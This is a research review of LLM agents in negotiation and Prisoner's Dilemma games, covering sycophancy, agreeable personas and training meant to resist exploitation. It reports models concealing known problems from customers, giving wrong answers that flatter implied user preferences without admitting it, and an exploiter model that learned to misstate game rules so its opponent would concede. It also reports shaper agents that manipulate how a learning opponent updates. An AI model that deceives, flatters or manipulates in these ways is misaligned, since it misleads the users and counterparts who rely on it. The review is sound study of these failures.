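Much of this loss looks like carelessness rather than deference. In 54% to 89% of the cases where an agent followed bad advice, depending on the model, it had accepted the advice as fact without examining it. Appeals to the user's authority accounted for 2% to 10%.

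The customer service tasks come closest to negotiation, because the agent works for a company and must apply its policies to a customer who wants something. In the basic version, the simulated customers accepted correction, so the agent only had to speak up. The three Gemini models recognised the problem in their private reasoning in 92% of conversations on average. In 23 to 34% of those conversations, depending on the model, they never told the customer, which carelessness doesn't explain.

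In a harder version, the customers insisted on their suggestion until the agent explained why it wouldn't help. On retail tasks, this changed the losses only slightly, from 24% to 26% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and from 34% to 32% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. When Gemini 3.7 Flash was told to expect insistence and defend its reasoning, its loss fell to 4%, so most of the loss was not due to a lack of ability.

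An agent can also fail a task without losing money to the customer. In one airline conversation, the agent refused compensation that the policy ruled out, then transferred the call when the angry customer demanded a supervisor. Wu and colleagues describe this as surrender, but the agent gave the customer no compensation.

Agents can recover from bad advice when they have a way to check it. On a coding benchmark, agents told to always follow the wrong suggestion still solved 50 to 61% of the tasks because they could run tests and correct themselves. A negotiator can rarely check a seller's claim about a rival offer in the same way.

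### Hints that sway models more than objections

A user can influence an agent without asking it for anything. In *The Price of Agreement*, Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues (2026) gave eight models financial questions with known answers and tried to sway them in three ways. A *rebuttal* told the model that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was. A *contradiction* also proposed an incorrect alternative. In the third condition, the prompt instead contained invented details about the user's beliefs, preferences and past behaviour that favoured a wrong answer. The table shows accuracy on FinanceBench, the easier of the study's two benchmarks.

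| Model | No pressure | Rebuttal | Contradiction | Implied preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89% | 83% | 69% | 55% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 91% | 87% | 49% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 83% | 83% | 84% | 47% |
| GLM-4.7 | 81% | 73% | 70% | 27% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 79% | 74% | 76% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 71% | 71% | 24% |

GPT-5.2 lost 38 percentage points when the prompt implied what the user would like to hear, but a test that only contradicts the model would have found nothing wrong with it. In 76% of its wrong answers to these prompts, it didn't acknowledge that the implied preference had affected its answer.

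Anthropic's models did not always fit this pattern. On the harder benchmark, Finance Agent, Opus 4.5's accuracy fell from 65% to 44% after a contradiction but was 66% with implied preferences. Sonnet 4.5's fell from 62% to 36% after a contradiction and to 48% with implied preferences.

The car sellers described earlier made a similar mistake when they moved toward what they knew the buyer wanted and got little in return. Tests of negotiating agents should therefore include opponents who only reveal what they want, as well as opponents who demand it. The cases differ, however, because the agent in the financial study was working for the user. An agent has good reason to consider its user's preferences, but not to get a company's figures wrong because of them.

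### Agreeable personalities in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Having a model play an agreeable character tends to make it more sycophantic. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) had 13 small open models play 275 characters and respond to 4,950 prompts in which a user stated an opinion and invited agreement. In nine of the models, the more agreeable characters agreed with users more often, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.87. In GPT-OSS-20B, the largest model, the correlation was negative (−0.48).

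However, playing a character made most of the models less sycophantic overall. Llama 3.1 8B agreed with users 36% of the time as an ordinary assistant and 5% of the time, on average, when it played a character. An agreeable character may therefore still be less sycophantic than the assistant it replaces.

Shah and colleagues didn't test how the characters treat opponents, but Sakai and colleagues had models play against five simple programs: one that always cooperated, one that always defected, one that moved at random, tit-for-tat and grim trigger. They set one of the Big Five scores in the prompt to 1 or 5 and left the other four at the values the model had given itself. Agreeableness had the strongest and most consistent effect on cooperation in GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5.

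Whether extra cooperation is harmful depends on the opponent. When Sakai and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o their own personality scores, which were fairly agreeable, the models cooperated significantly more only with the constant defector and the random player. Neither opponent reciprocates, so the extra cooperation lost the models points without any gain in return.

By contrast, GPT-5's cooperation with the constant defector rose only slightly, while its cooperation with the unconditional cooperator, tit-for-tat and grim trigger approached 100%. It must therefore have mostly stopped defecting in the last round. That change lowers its score by up to 2 points a game but treats a willing partner better.

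Sakai and colleagues conclude that high agreeableness had less effect on cooperation with exploitative opponents in each newer model, but their statistics do not fully support this. Raising agreeableness from the model's own score to the maximum significantly increased GPT-4o's cooperation with the constant defector, but did not significantly change GPT-3.5-turbo's play with any single opponent. GPT-3.5-turbo may have had less room to change because it already cooperated with defectors often.

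These models may only have been acting out a description. To avoid this problem, Ong and colleagues left out the description and made Mistral-Nemo more agreeable by changing its internal activations. The change made the model cooperate more with a partner that always defected, and it also made the model more honest. In a version of the game where players announced their moves, the unmodified model's announcement differed from its move 70% of the time. For the agreeable version, this fell to zero with an altruistic partner and 10% with a selfish one.

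Ong and colleagues also paired modified models with one another. Their version of the game counts years in prison, so lower totals are better. Two agreeable players together served 60% fewer years than two unmodified ones, but across all pairings, agreeable players were consistently among those with the worst individual results. This is the best evidence in these experiments that agreeableness itself causes exploitation, although it comes from one 12-billion-parameter model and one set of payoffs.

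### Agreeable personalities in negotiation

Prompting agents to be agreeable seems to matter less when they negotiate. Jiang and Akçakır (2025), in *Explicit Cooperation Shapes Human-Like Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation*, ran role-plays in which each side had an alternative if the talks failed. Without explicit instructions to cooperate, agents succeeded 50 to 80% less often than with them, and 50 to 60% less often than people in earlier studies. Prompts that described an agreeable personality had only a marginal effect, and other traits had no systematic effect.

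*Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026) also reports modest results. Highly agreeable agents reached agreement in 20% of refund negotiations, compared with about 10% for agents low in extraversion or neuroticism. In a joint survival task, highly agreeable agents reached consensus in 90% of cases, compared with 70% for agents low in agreeableness. These figures don't show whether the agreeable side accepted worse terms.

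The Prisoner's Dilemma may exaggerate the effect of an agreeable prompt because one of its two moves is called "Cooperate". A model told it is agreeable needs little reasoning to pick that move. Sakai and colleagues reject the simplest form of this objection, since a model that only matched words would cooperate with everyone, and the models they tested adjusted to their opponents. But the wording could still make a strategic player more likely to cooperate. In a negotiation, no move has that label, so the model must decide what an agreeable person would offer. A friendly tone may be enough to fit the description, since the MIT competition showed that an agent can be warm without conceding.

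An agent that cooperates because its principal told it to is not necessarily weak toward the other side. If instructions affect an agent's behavior more than its personality does, a company whose agent gives too much away should first check what it told the agent to do.

### From the user to the opponent

Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, suggest that training for agreeableness could make an agent concede too early. In their bargaining game, two agents divide 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. One agent values A at 2 points a unit and B at 1, and the other has the opposite values. Together they gain 400 points if each takes all of the good it prefers, but 300, or 75% of the maximum, if they split both goods evenly.

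When Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout each played against a copy of itself without a set procedure, their successful deals averaged 75% and 76% of the maximum, almost exactly what an even split would produce. An even split isn't exploitation, because each side gets 150 points instead of 200 and neither gains from the other's loss. Premature concessions could lead to such deals, but so could a preference for even splits or a failure to notice the better trade. Albayaydh and Zhao acknowledge that their experiments don't test the sycophancy explanation.

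The explanation also assumes that a model treats an opponent as it treats a user. A model should accommodate its user to some degree, and sycophancy takes this too far, but the model has no duty to serve an opponent. An agent that is sycophantic toward its principal might even bargain too hard. Suppose the laptop seller believes the machine is worth $1,200. If the agent agrees instead of mentioning that a nearby shop charges $750, it will turn down every reasonable offer.

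Gemini 3 Pro's results in two studies suggest that a model can be highly sycophantic toward users without being lenient toward defectors. Its accuracy on FinanceBench fell further than any other model's when the prompt implied the user's preferences, but in Affonso's games it rarely cooperated after a defection and always defected in the last round. The two settings differ too much for a firm conclusion.

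Accommodation may also spread from users to others. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points across 14 models. An earlier conversation full of personal details also raised it, even when that conversation came from a different person, so the models were not responding only to the current user's views.

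The format of a negotiation may encourage a model to treat its opponent as a user. Chat models receive the user's messages in a marked part of the conversation, and in Albayaydh and Zhao's sample code, the opponent's messages arrive in the same place. A model that habitually accommodates whoever speaks there could accommodate its opponent too.

The financial study offers mixed evidence on whether the placement of implied preferences matters. GPT-5.2 scored 49% on FinanceBench when the preferences were in the prompt and 79% when a tool supplied them. But on Finance Agent, Opus 4.5 scored 66% with the preferences in the prompt and 54% when a tool supplied them.

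Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on persuasive dialogues, which didn't involve human preference ratings, was the clearest case of training that weakened a model against another agent. That fits Yang and colleagues' finding that much of the habit of agreeing is in place before preference training. Negotiation rewards can also create a bias toward agreement, as Bergemann and colleagues found when their training gave no credit for walking away from a bad deal.

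A direct test would measure sycophancy and exploitability in the same model. Suppose an agent is buying the laptop for a client and can see a record that nobody else has made an offer. In one version, the client mistakenly says that a rival has offered $800, and in the other, the seller says so. If the agent accepts the claim equally often from both, it probably accommodates whoever is speaking. If it corrects the seller but not the client, its sycophancy is weak evidence of how it will treat opponents.

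Researchers could run the same test on the OLMo 3 checkpoints from each stage of training, and also have each checkpoint play against an opponent that always defects. They could then see whether sycophancy and exploitability rise at the same stage, and whether that stage is preference training.

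## Training agents to cooperate without being exploited

Training in the right games might help an agent cooperate better, even if ordinary training can leave it too accommodating. The models that learned to haggle over prices and the buyer that later faced hostile sellers each practised against a fixed model. Training two agents at once is harder because the best move for each depends on what the other is learning. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained small open models in pairs to see whether they could learn to cooperate with each other without giving way to greedy opponents.

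### A round of Trust-and-Split

The main game, Trust-and-Split, has ten rounds. In each round, two players divide ten coins. Each player privately receives a different hand: rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other.

Suppose Alice has rock and Bob has scissors. Rock beats scissors, so Alice values the coins more, but neither player knows this yet because they can't see each other's hands. Each sends one message. Alice writes that she has rock, and Bob replies that he has scissors. They then propose, at the same time, how many coins to keep. Each player receives

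10 × own proposal / (10 or the sum of both proposals, whichever is larger)

If Alice asks for ten coins and Bob for none, she gets 100 points and he gets nothing. If both ask for ten, the proposals add up to 20, so each receives five coins, worth 50 points to Alice and 5 to Bob. Each then sees the other's hand and proposal, so Alice can find out whether Bob lied.

When Bob asks for nothing, he gives up 5 points and Alice gains 50. Each player can expect the winning hand in half the rounds, so both do better over time if the player with the losing hand gives way. The table shows the average points per round for honest players, with the row player's points first.

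| | Other player yields with a losing hand | Other player always asks for ten |
|---|---|---|
| Yields with a losing hand | 50, 50 | 25, 52.5 |
| Always asks for ten | 52.5, 25 | 27.5, 27.5 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a greedy player gains only 2.5 points a round, while the other loses 25. A player can gain a little more by lying. If Bob convinces Alice that he has the winning hand and she asks for nothing, he gets 10 points instead of 5, and she gets none.

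### Rewarding each agent's own payoff, or the sum

Piche and colleagues first rewarded each agent only for its own points. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that makes a choice more likely if it led to a better result than comparable games did. Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all became greedy in Trust-and-Split, in a Prisoner's Dilemma with the actions renamed "A" and "B", and in Split No-Comm, where players divide hats, books and balls without exchanging messages. In Trust-and-Split, the agents told each other the truth about their hands and then asked for all ten coins. Two greedy agents earned 27.5 points each per round.

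This kind of training treats the partner as part of the environment. Whatever the partner does, asking for more coins with a losing hand earns a few extra points, so the training reinforces it. The partner learns to do the same, and both end up with about half of what they could have earned.

Ordinary post-training may already push models this way. In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) compared three versions of seven open models: the base model, a supervised fine-tuned version, and a later version trained on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played one another for 200 rounds. When the prompt showed the last forty rounds instead of the last two, cooperation fell by about 1 percentage point in the base models, 8 in the fine-tuned models and 11 in the later versions. But the base models' choices look more like guessing than cooperation. In a game where each player could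 pay to benefit the others, they paid about 54% of the time whether the benefit was large or small.

Piche and colleagues then rewarded both agents for the sum of their points. The resulting agents earned 49.9 points each when they played together, almost the maximum, but only 17.5 against the greedy agents, which earned 50.6. An agent that asked for all ten coins whenever it had the winning hand would have averaged at least 25, so these agents must have asked for fewer even when the coins were worth more to them. Training them to maximize the total had led them to cooperate with any opponent.

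### Advantage Alignment

*Opponent shaping* methods train an agent to account for how its behaviour changes what others learn. An early method, LOLA, did this by calculating the opponent's next learning step, but the computation this requires grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for language models. In *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) introduced a method that needs less computation. They assumed that each opponent tries to maximise its own payoff and is more likely to choose actions with higher payoffs. An agent can then influence an opponent by changing the payoffs of the opponent's actions.

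Their method, Advantage Alignment, changes the credit that training gives to each choice. Player 1's credit in round *t* is

*C*(*t*) = *A*₁(*t*) + *βγ* × *A*₂(*t*) × *S*(*t*)

where

*S*(*t*) = *γA*₁(*t* − 1) + *γ*²*A*₁(*t* − 2) + …

Training makes a choice more likely if *C*(*t*) is positive and less likely if it is negative. *A*₁(*t*), player 1's *advantage*, is how many more points player 1 earned from round *t* onwards than in comparable games, with later points counting for less. *A*₂(*t*) is the same quantity for player 2. *S*(*t*) is the sum of player 1's earlier advantages, with more weight on recent rounds. *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly that weight fades, and *β* scales the second term.

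Suppose *β* is 1, *γ* is 0.9 and the players have completed one round. Player 1 now makes a choice that loses it 1 point and gives player 2 three points, so *A*₁ is −1 and *A*₂ is 3. If player 1's advantage in the first round was 2, then *S* is 1.8 and the credit is −1 + 0.9 × 3 × 1.8, or 3.86, so training encourages the generous choice. If player 1's advantage in the first round was −2, then *S* is −1.8 and the credit is −5.86, so training discourages the same choice. When *S* is negative, training also rewards choices that hurt player 2, so an agent can learn to retaliate.

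The two simpler rewards fit the same pattern. Setting *β* to zero leaves only the agent's own advantage, which produces greedy agents. Rewarding the sum gives a credit of *A*₁ + *A*₂, so the other player's gain counts in full however badly that player has behaved. Advantage Alignment instead makes the weight on the other player's gain depend on how the game has gone so far.

A large *β* can reward an agent for doing badly when its partner also does badly, because the product of *S* and *A*₂ is positive when both are negative. Piche and colleagues therefore used the smallest *β* that reliably moved training away from greed.

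They also made two changes to suit language models. They calculated advantages by comparing games with the same random deals, so that a lucky hand didn't count as a good choice. In about half the games, the agent played an earlier version of itself. The next table shows average points per round in self-play when they removed one component at a time, with three training runs for each version.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
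|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| Without the alignment term | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |
| Without earlier versions | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| Without comparing identical deals | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |

Only the alignment term made a large difference in all three games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, which had the usual payoffs, agents trained without it earned 1 point a round, the result of constant mutual defection.

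### Scores against three kinds of partner

For the main results, Piche and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B eight times with each method. This table gives the row agent's average points per round in Trust-and-Split.

| | Against greedy agent | Against summed-reward agent | Against Advantage Alignment agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy agent | 27.5 | 50.6 | 30.0 |
| Summed-reward agent | 17.5 | 49.9 | 37.1 |
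| Advantage Alignment agent | 26.2 | 44.9 | 41.6 |

Advantage Alignment agents earned 41.6 points each in self-play and lost narrowly to greedy agents, 26.2 to 30.0. In a sample game, one of them became greedy after its partner did, then went back to cooperating once its partner had done so.

The self-play average combines two different outcomes. Two of the eight runs produced greedy agents, which earn about 27.5 points each. Given the overall average, the other six runs must have averaged about 46, close to the maximum of 50.

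Tewolde and colleagues study changes to the game partly because, they argue, some other approaches to making agents cooperate depend on well-meaning users or companies to adopt them. The table suggests that a company might adopt Advantage Alignment out of self-interest. In a population of only greedy and Advantage Alignment agents, the Advantage Alignment agents earn more on average once they make up just over a tenth of the total. Summed-reward agents would earn less than greedy ones no matter how common they became.

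### Exploiters trained against a frozen agent

Piche and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B to earn as much as possible against GPT-OSS-120B, which they kept frozen and ran at low reasoning effort. Qwen2.5-7B did badly at first, began to win after about 50 training steps and kept widening its lead.

The exploiter won partly by misstating the rules. In one example, GPT-OSS-120B had rock and the exploiter had scissors. The exploiter claimed that scissors beat rock, which would make the coins worth more to it, and said GPT-OSS-120B should therefore ask for fewer. GPT-OSS-120B agreed. It could have rejected the claim without further evidence, but it spent its reasoning on arithmetic and didn't consider that its partner might be deceiving it. In a single training run against GPT-5 Nano, also at low reasoning effort, another exploiter learned the same trick after about 150 steps.

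When the frozen opponent was an Advantage Alignment agent, however, the would-be exploiter learned to cooperate because it couldn't earn more any other way. This result is averaged over eight runs and fits the scores above, where an agent facing an Advantage Alignment partner earned 41.6 points by behaving the same way and 30.0 by being greedy.

But the contest was unequal, because the Advantage Alignment agent had trained on Trust-and-Split, while GPT-OSS-120B had not and was run at a low reasoning setting. The comparison shows what training on this game can achieve, but not whether the agent would detect a false claim in a different game, or whether GPT-OSS-120B would still believe this one at a higher reasoning setting.

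The Advantage Alignment agent probably still has one weakness, the last round. An exploiter could cooperate for nine rounds and then ask for everything in the last. On average, this would gain the exploiter only 2.5 points over the whole game, too little to notice in the training curves.

### Taking advantage of a willing partner

Advantage Alignment agents earned 44.9 points against the summed-reward cooperators, who earned 37.1. This is at best a partial success as a test of cooperative competence, because the cooperators earned more than the 27.5 points they would have earned if both sides had been greedy, but less than the roughly 50 they could have had.

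Loyalty to a principal doesn't justify this behaviour, because it left the Advantage Alignment agents worse off too. Two summed-reward agents earned 49.9 points each, 5 more than the Advantage Alignment agents did.

However, the two failed runs may explain most of the gap. If those agents had treated cooperators as the purely greedy agents did, the other six runs would have averaged about 43 points for each side, with no exploitation. The reported spread between runs is slightly smaller than this would produce, so the failed agents were probably a little less greedy. Piche and colleagues could settle the question by publishing the scores for each run.

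In Split No-Comm, Advantage Alignment agents gained slightly by taking advantage of a program that always cooperated. They earned 134 points and the program earned 102.7, while full cooperation would have given each side 127.5. The failed runs don't explain this result, because even if two of the eight agents were completely greedy, the other six would have averaged about 131 to the program's 114.

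Exploiting a partner who never retaliates may show strategic skill, but like GPT-5's last-round defection, it falls short of cooperative competence. The willing partner gets less than it would have from cooperation, and the agent did not need to protect itself from that partner. This would also be a bad habit in a market where many agents are agreeable.

Training may not have discouraged the agents from exploiting partners that keep cooperating after mistreatment. The agents practised only with current and earlier versions of themselves, so they may rarely have met such partners. Adding these partners to training wouldn't be enough, because exploiting them increases the agents' reward. The reward would also have to account for the harm to them.

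### Asking for tit-for-tat in the prompt

Instructing a model takes much less time and computation than training it. Piche and colleagues told an untrained model to play tit-for-tat, using separate prompts to explain what cooperating and defecting meant in each game. The model roughly followed the strategy in the Prisoner's Dilemma but didn't cooperate reliably in Split No-Comm or Trust-and-Split.

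In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the model only has to copy a letter. In Trust-and-Split, it has to work out who had the winning hand in the last round, check whether the partner told the truth and asked for the right number of coins, and decide what to ask for in this round. A mistake at any step can make a cooperative partner look like a defector. The prompt told the model to punish defection by both lying about its hand and asking for every coin, so a partner punished by mistake would have two reasons to retaliate.

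A stronger model might follow the same instructions, so this result is weak evidence against prompting in general. A useful comparison would be to give the tit-for-tat prompt to a current frontier model and train an exploiter against it.

### Whether the training works elsewhere

Two of the eight runs produced greedy agents, a high failure rate when each run takes about 48 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip. In the failed runs, the probabilities used in training stopped matching those with which the model had generated its text. The updates got worse, and the model began to ignore the required format. A developer could spot these failures by having each agent play a copy of itself, and discard the greedy ones.

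The method may offer little help once agents have become greedy. Duque and colleagues prove that the alignment term vanishes at an equilibrium. Mutual greed is an equilibrium, so the term does not move two fully greedy agents away from it.

The method hasn't yet worked for a second model family. Piche and colleagues trained Olmo 3 7B three times on Trust-and-Split, using the settings they had chosen for Qwen. In every run, its outputs became malformed after about 400 steps. Settings chosen for Olmo might have prevented this, but for now all the positive results with language models come from one model released in 2024.

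### Penalising exploitability directly

A later method, Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization (SEPO), subtracts penalties from the agent's payoff. Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026), in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, define the objective as

payoff − *λ*ₑ × exploitability − *λ*_c × collusion − *λ*ₓ × harm to others

where each *λ* sets the weight of a penalty. They estimate exploitability from how much more a set of hostile programs earns against the agent than a fair result would give.

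They first trained two small models to imitate expert strategies and then applied SEPO. The table gives exploitability at each stage, where lower is better. The games use different scales, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Model and game | Original model | After imitation | After SEPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B, negotiation over several items | 0.06 | 6.03 | 0.14 |
| Qwen 3.5-4B, negotiation over one item | 1.50 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
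| Qwen 3.5-4B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 5.00 | 3.13 | 1.25 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, auction | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5-4B, simplified poker | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.85 |

Imitation made Gemma far easier to exploit in negotiation because the model learned to concede on every item. Fine-tuning clearly produced an agreeable negotiator here, even though the examples came from strategies meant to be sound. After SEPO, Gemma was almost as hard to exploit as the original model, and its average payoff rose from 6.04 to 10.93. Arumugam and colleagues say that imitation weakened resistance to exploitation in every game, but the last three rows contradict this. The poker result also depended on when training stopped, since an earlier version of the same Qwen agent scored zero.

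It is unclear whether the penalties caused the improvement. GRPO learns only from differences between the games in a group, so a penalty that is the same for every game in the group has no effect. Arumugam and colleagues recognise this and say that they calculate exploitability separately for each game, but their pseudocode subtracts the same penalty from every game. They also didn't train a comparison model on payoff alone. Such a model might have become harder to exploit too, by learning to ask for more.

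### Practising with varied partners

Agents may be able to learn reciprocity without a special formula if they practise with sufficiently varied partners. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained small sequence models on a hundred-round Prisoner's Dilemma, rewarding each only for its own points. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against simple programs with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round. The agents were not told which kind of partner they had.

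Weis and colleagues traced how the learning agents came to cooperate with one another. Playing with varied partners first taught each agent to work out whom it was facing and adapt during the game. This adaptability made it vulnerable to extortion. When two agents that had learned to extort played each other, each pushed the other to cooperate more, until both cooperated.

Without the simple programs, the agents fell into mutual defection. The same happened when the researchers told each agent who its partner was. An agent that already knows its partner has less reason to adapt to what the partner does, so the partner has less influence over it.

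This helps explain why practice against earlier versions of the same agent didn't prevent greed when Piche and colleagues removed the alignment term. Those earlier versions were probably too similar to teach an agent to adapt. Nobody has shown that a mixed pool would be enough for a large language model that has to negotiate in words.

Practice on a variety of games can also make agents do worse. Madmoun and Lahlou (2026) took agents through a series of increasingly complex games and found that their payoffs in a public goods game with punishment fell by 27.4%. They suggest that playing too many games in which defection is the stable outcome can lead agents to expect defection everywhere.

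### Agents that keep learning

Piche and colleagues froze their agents before testing them. A company might instead let an agent keep learning from its negotiations, which gives opponents another way to exploit it. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) demonstrated this with two copies of Gemma 2 2B playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. One copy updated itself after every twenty-round game to increase its own points. The other, the "shaper", updated itself only after five games, so its training rewarded play that changed what its opponent learned.

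The shaper cooperated enough to keep its opponent cooperating, then gradually stopped. It ended up earning 3.96 points a round, while its opponent earned 0.10. The opponent could have earned at least 1 point a round by always defecting, so learning from its own payoff left it worse off than never cooperating.

The same technique can also lead an opponent to cooperate. When Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the shaper's payoffs so that mutual cooperation was its best outcome, both players learned to cooperate. When they instead rewarded the shaper for the sum of both players' points, the shaper cooperated while its opponent defected.

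Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, try to protect the learning process from exploitation. They train the rule by which an agent updates its strategy, then train opponents to exploit that rule and add these opponents to the ones it trains against. The resulting rule ranked first on average in tournaments against established opponent-shaping methods. So far, it has been used only with small networks in simple games.

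Advantage Alignment needs the opponent's payoffs during training, but not once the rule is trained. These are easy to get when one developer trains both sides, but not when the opponent belongs to another company. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, avoid this requirement by having an agent estimate what an outcome would be worth to it in the other player's position. The agent learns one strategy that adds this estimate to its own payoff and another that subtracts it, and switches between them according to how cooperative the other player has been. The estimate makes sense only if both players have the same actions and similar incentives, so it would suit two traders better than a landlord and a tenant.

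### More than two players

Piche and colleagues tested only two-player games. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) extends the Advantage Alignment formula to larger groups by adding a separate term for each other player. But every term contains the same sum of the agent's own recent advantages. If one free rider makes the agent's results worse, that sum turns negative and the formula discourages helping anyone, including those who contributed. Withholding contributions in a public goods game has the same problem.

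Agents in groups may therefore need to track who did what. *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) trained small networks to judge others from direct experience and gossip. In a ten-player game where agents could help one another at a cost, these networks outperformed LOLA and another opponent-shaping method. Cooperation fell when the researchers removed either source of information. But all ten players were copies of the same learner, so the comparison doesn't show how well reputation protects them from an outsider that takes help and gives none.
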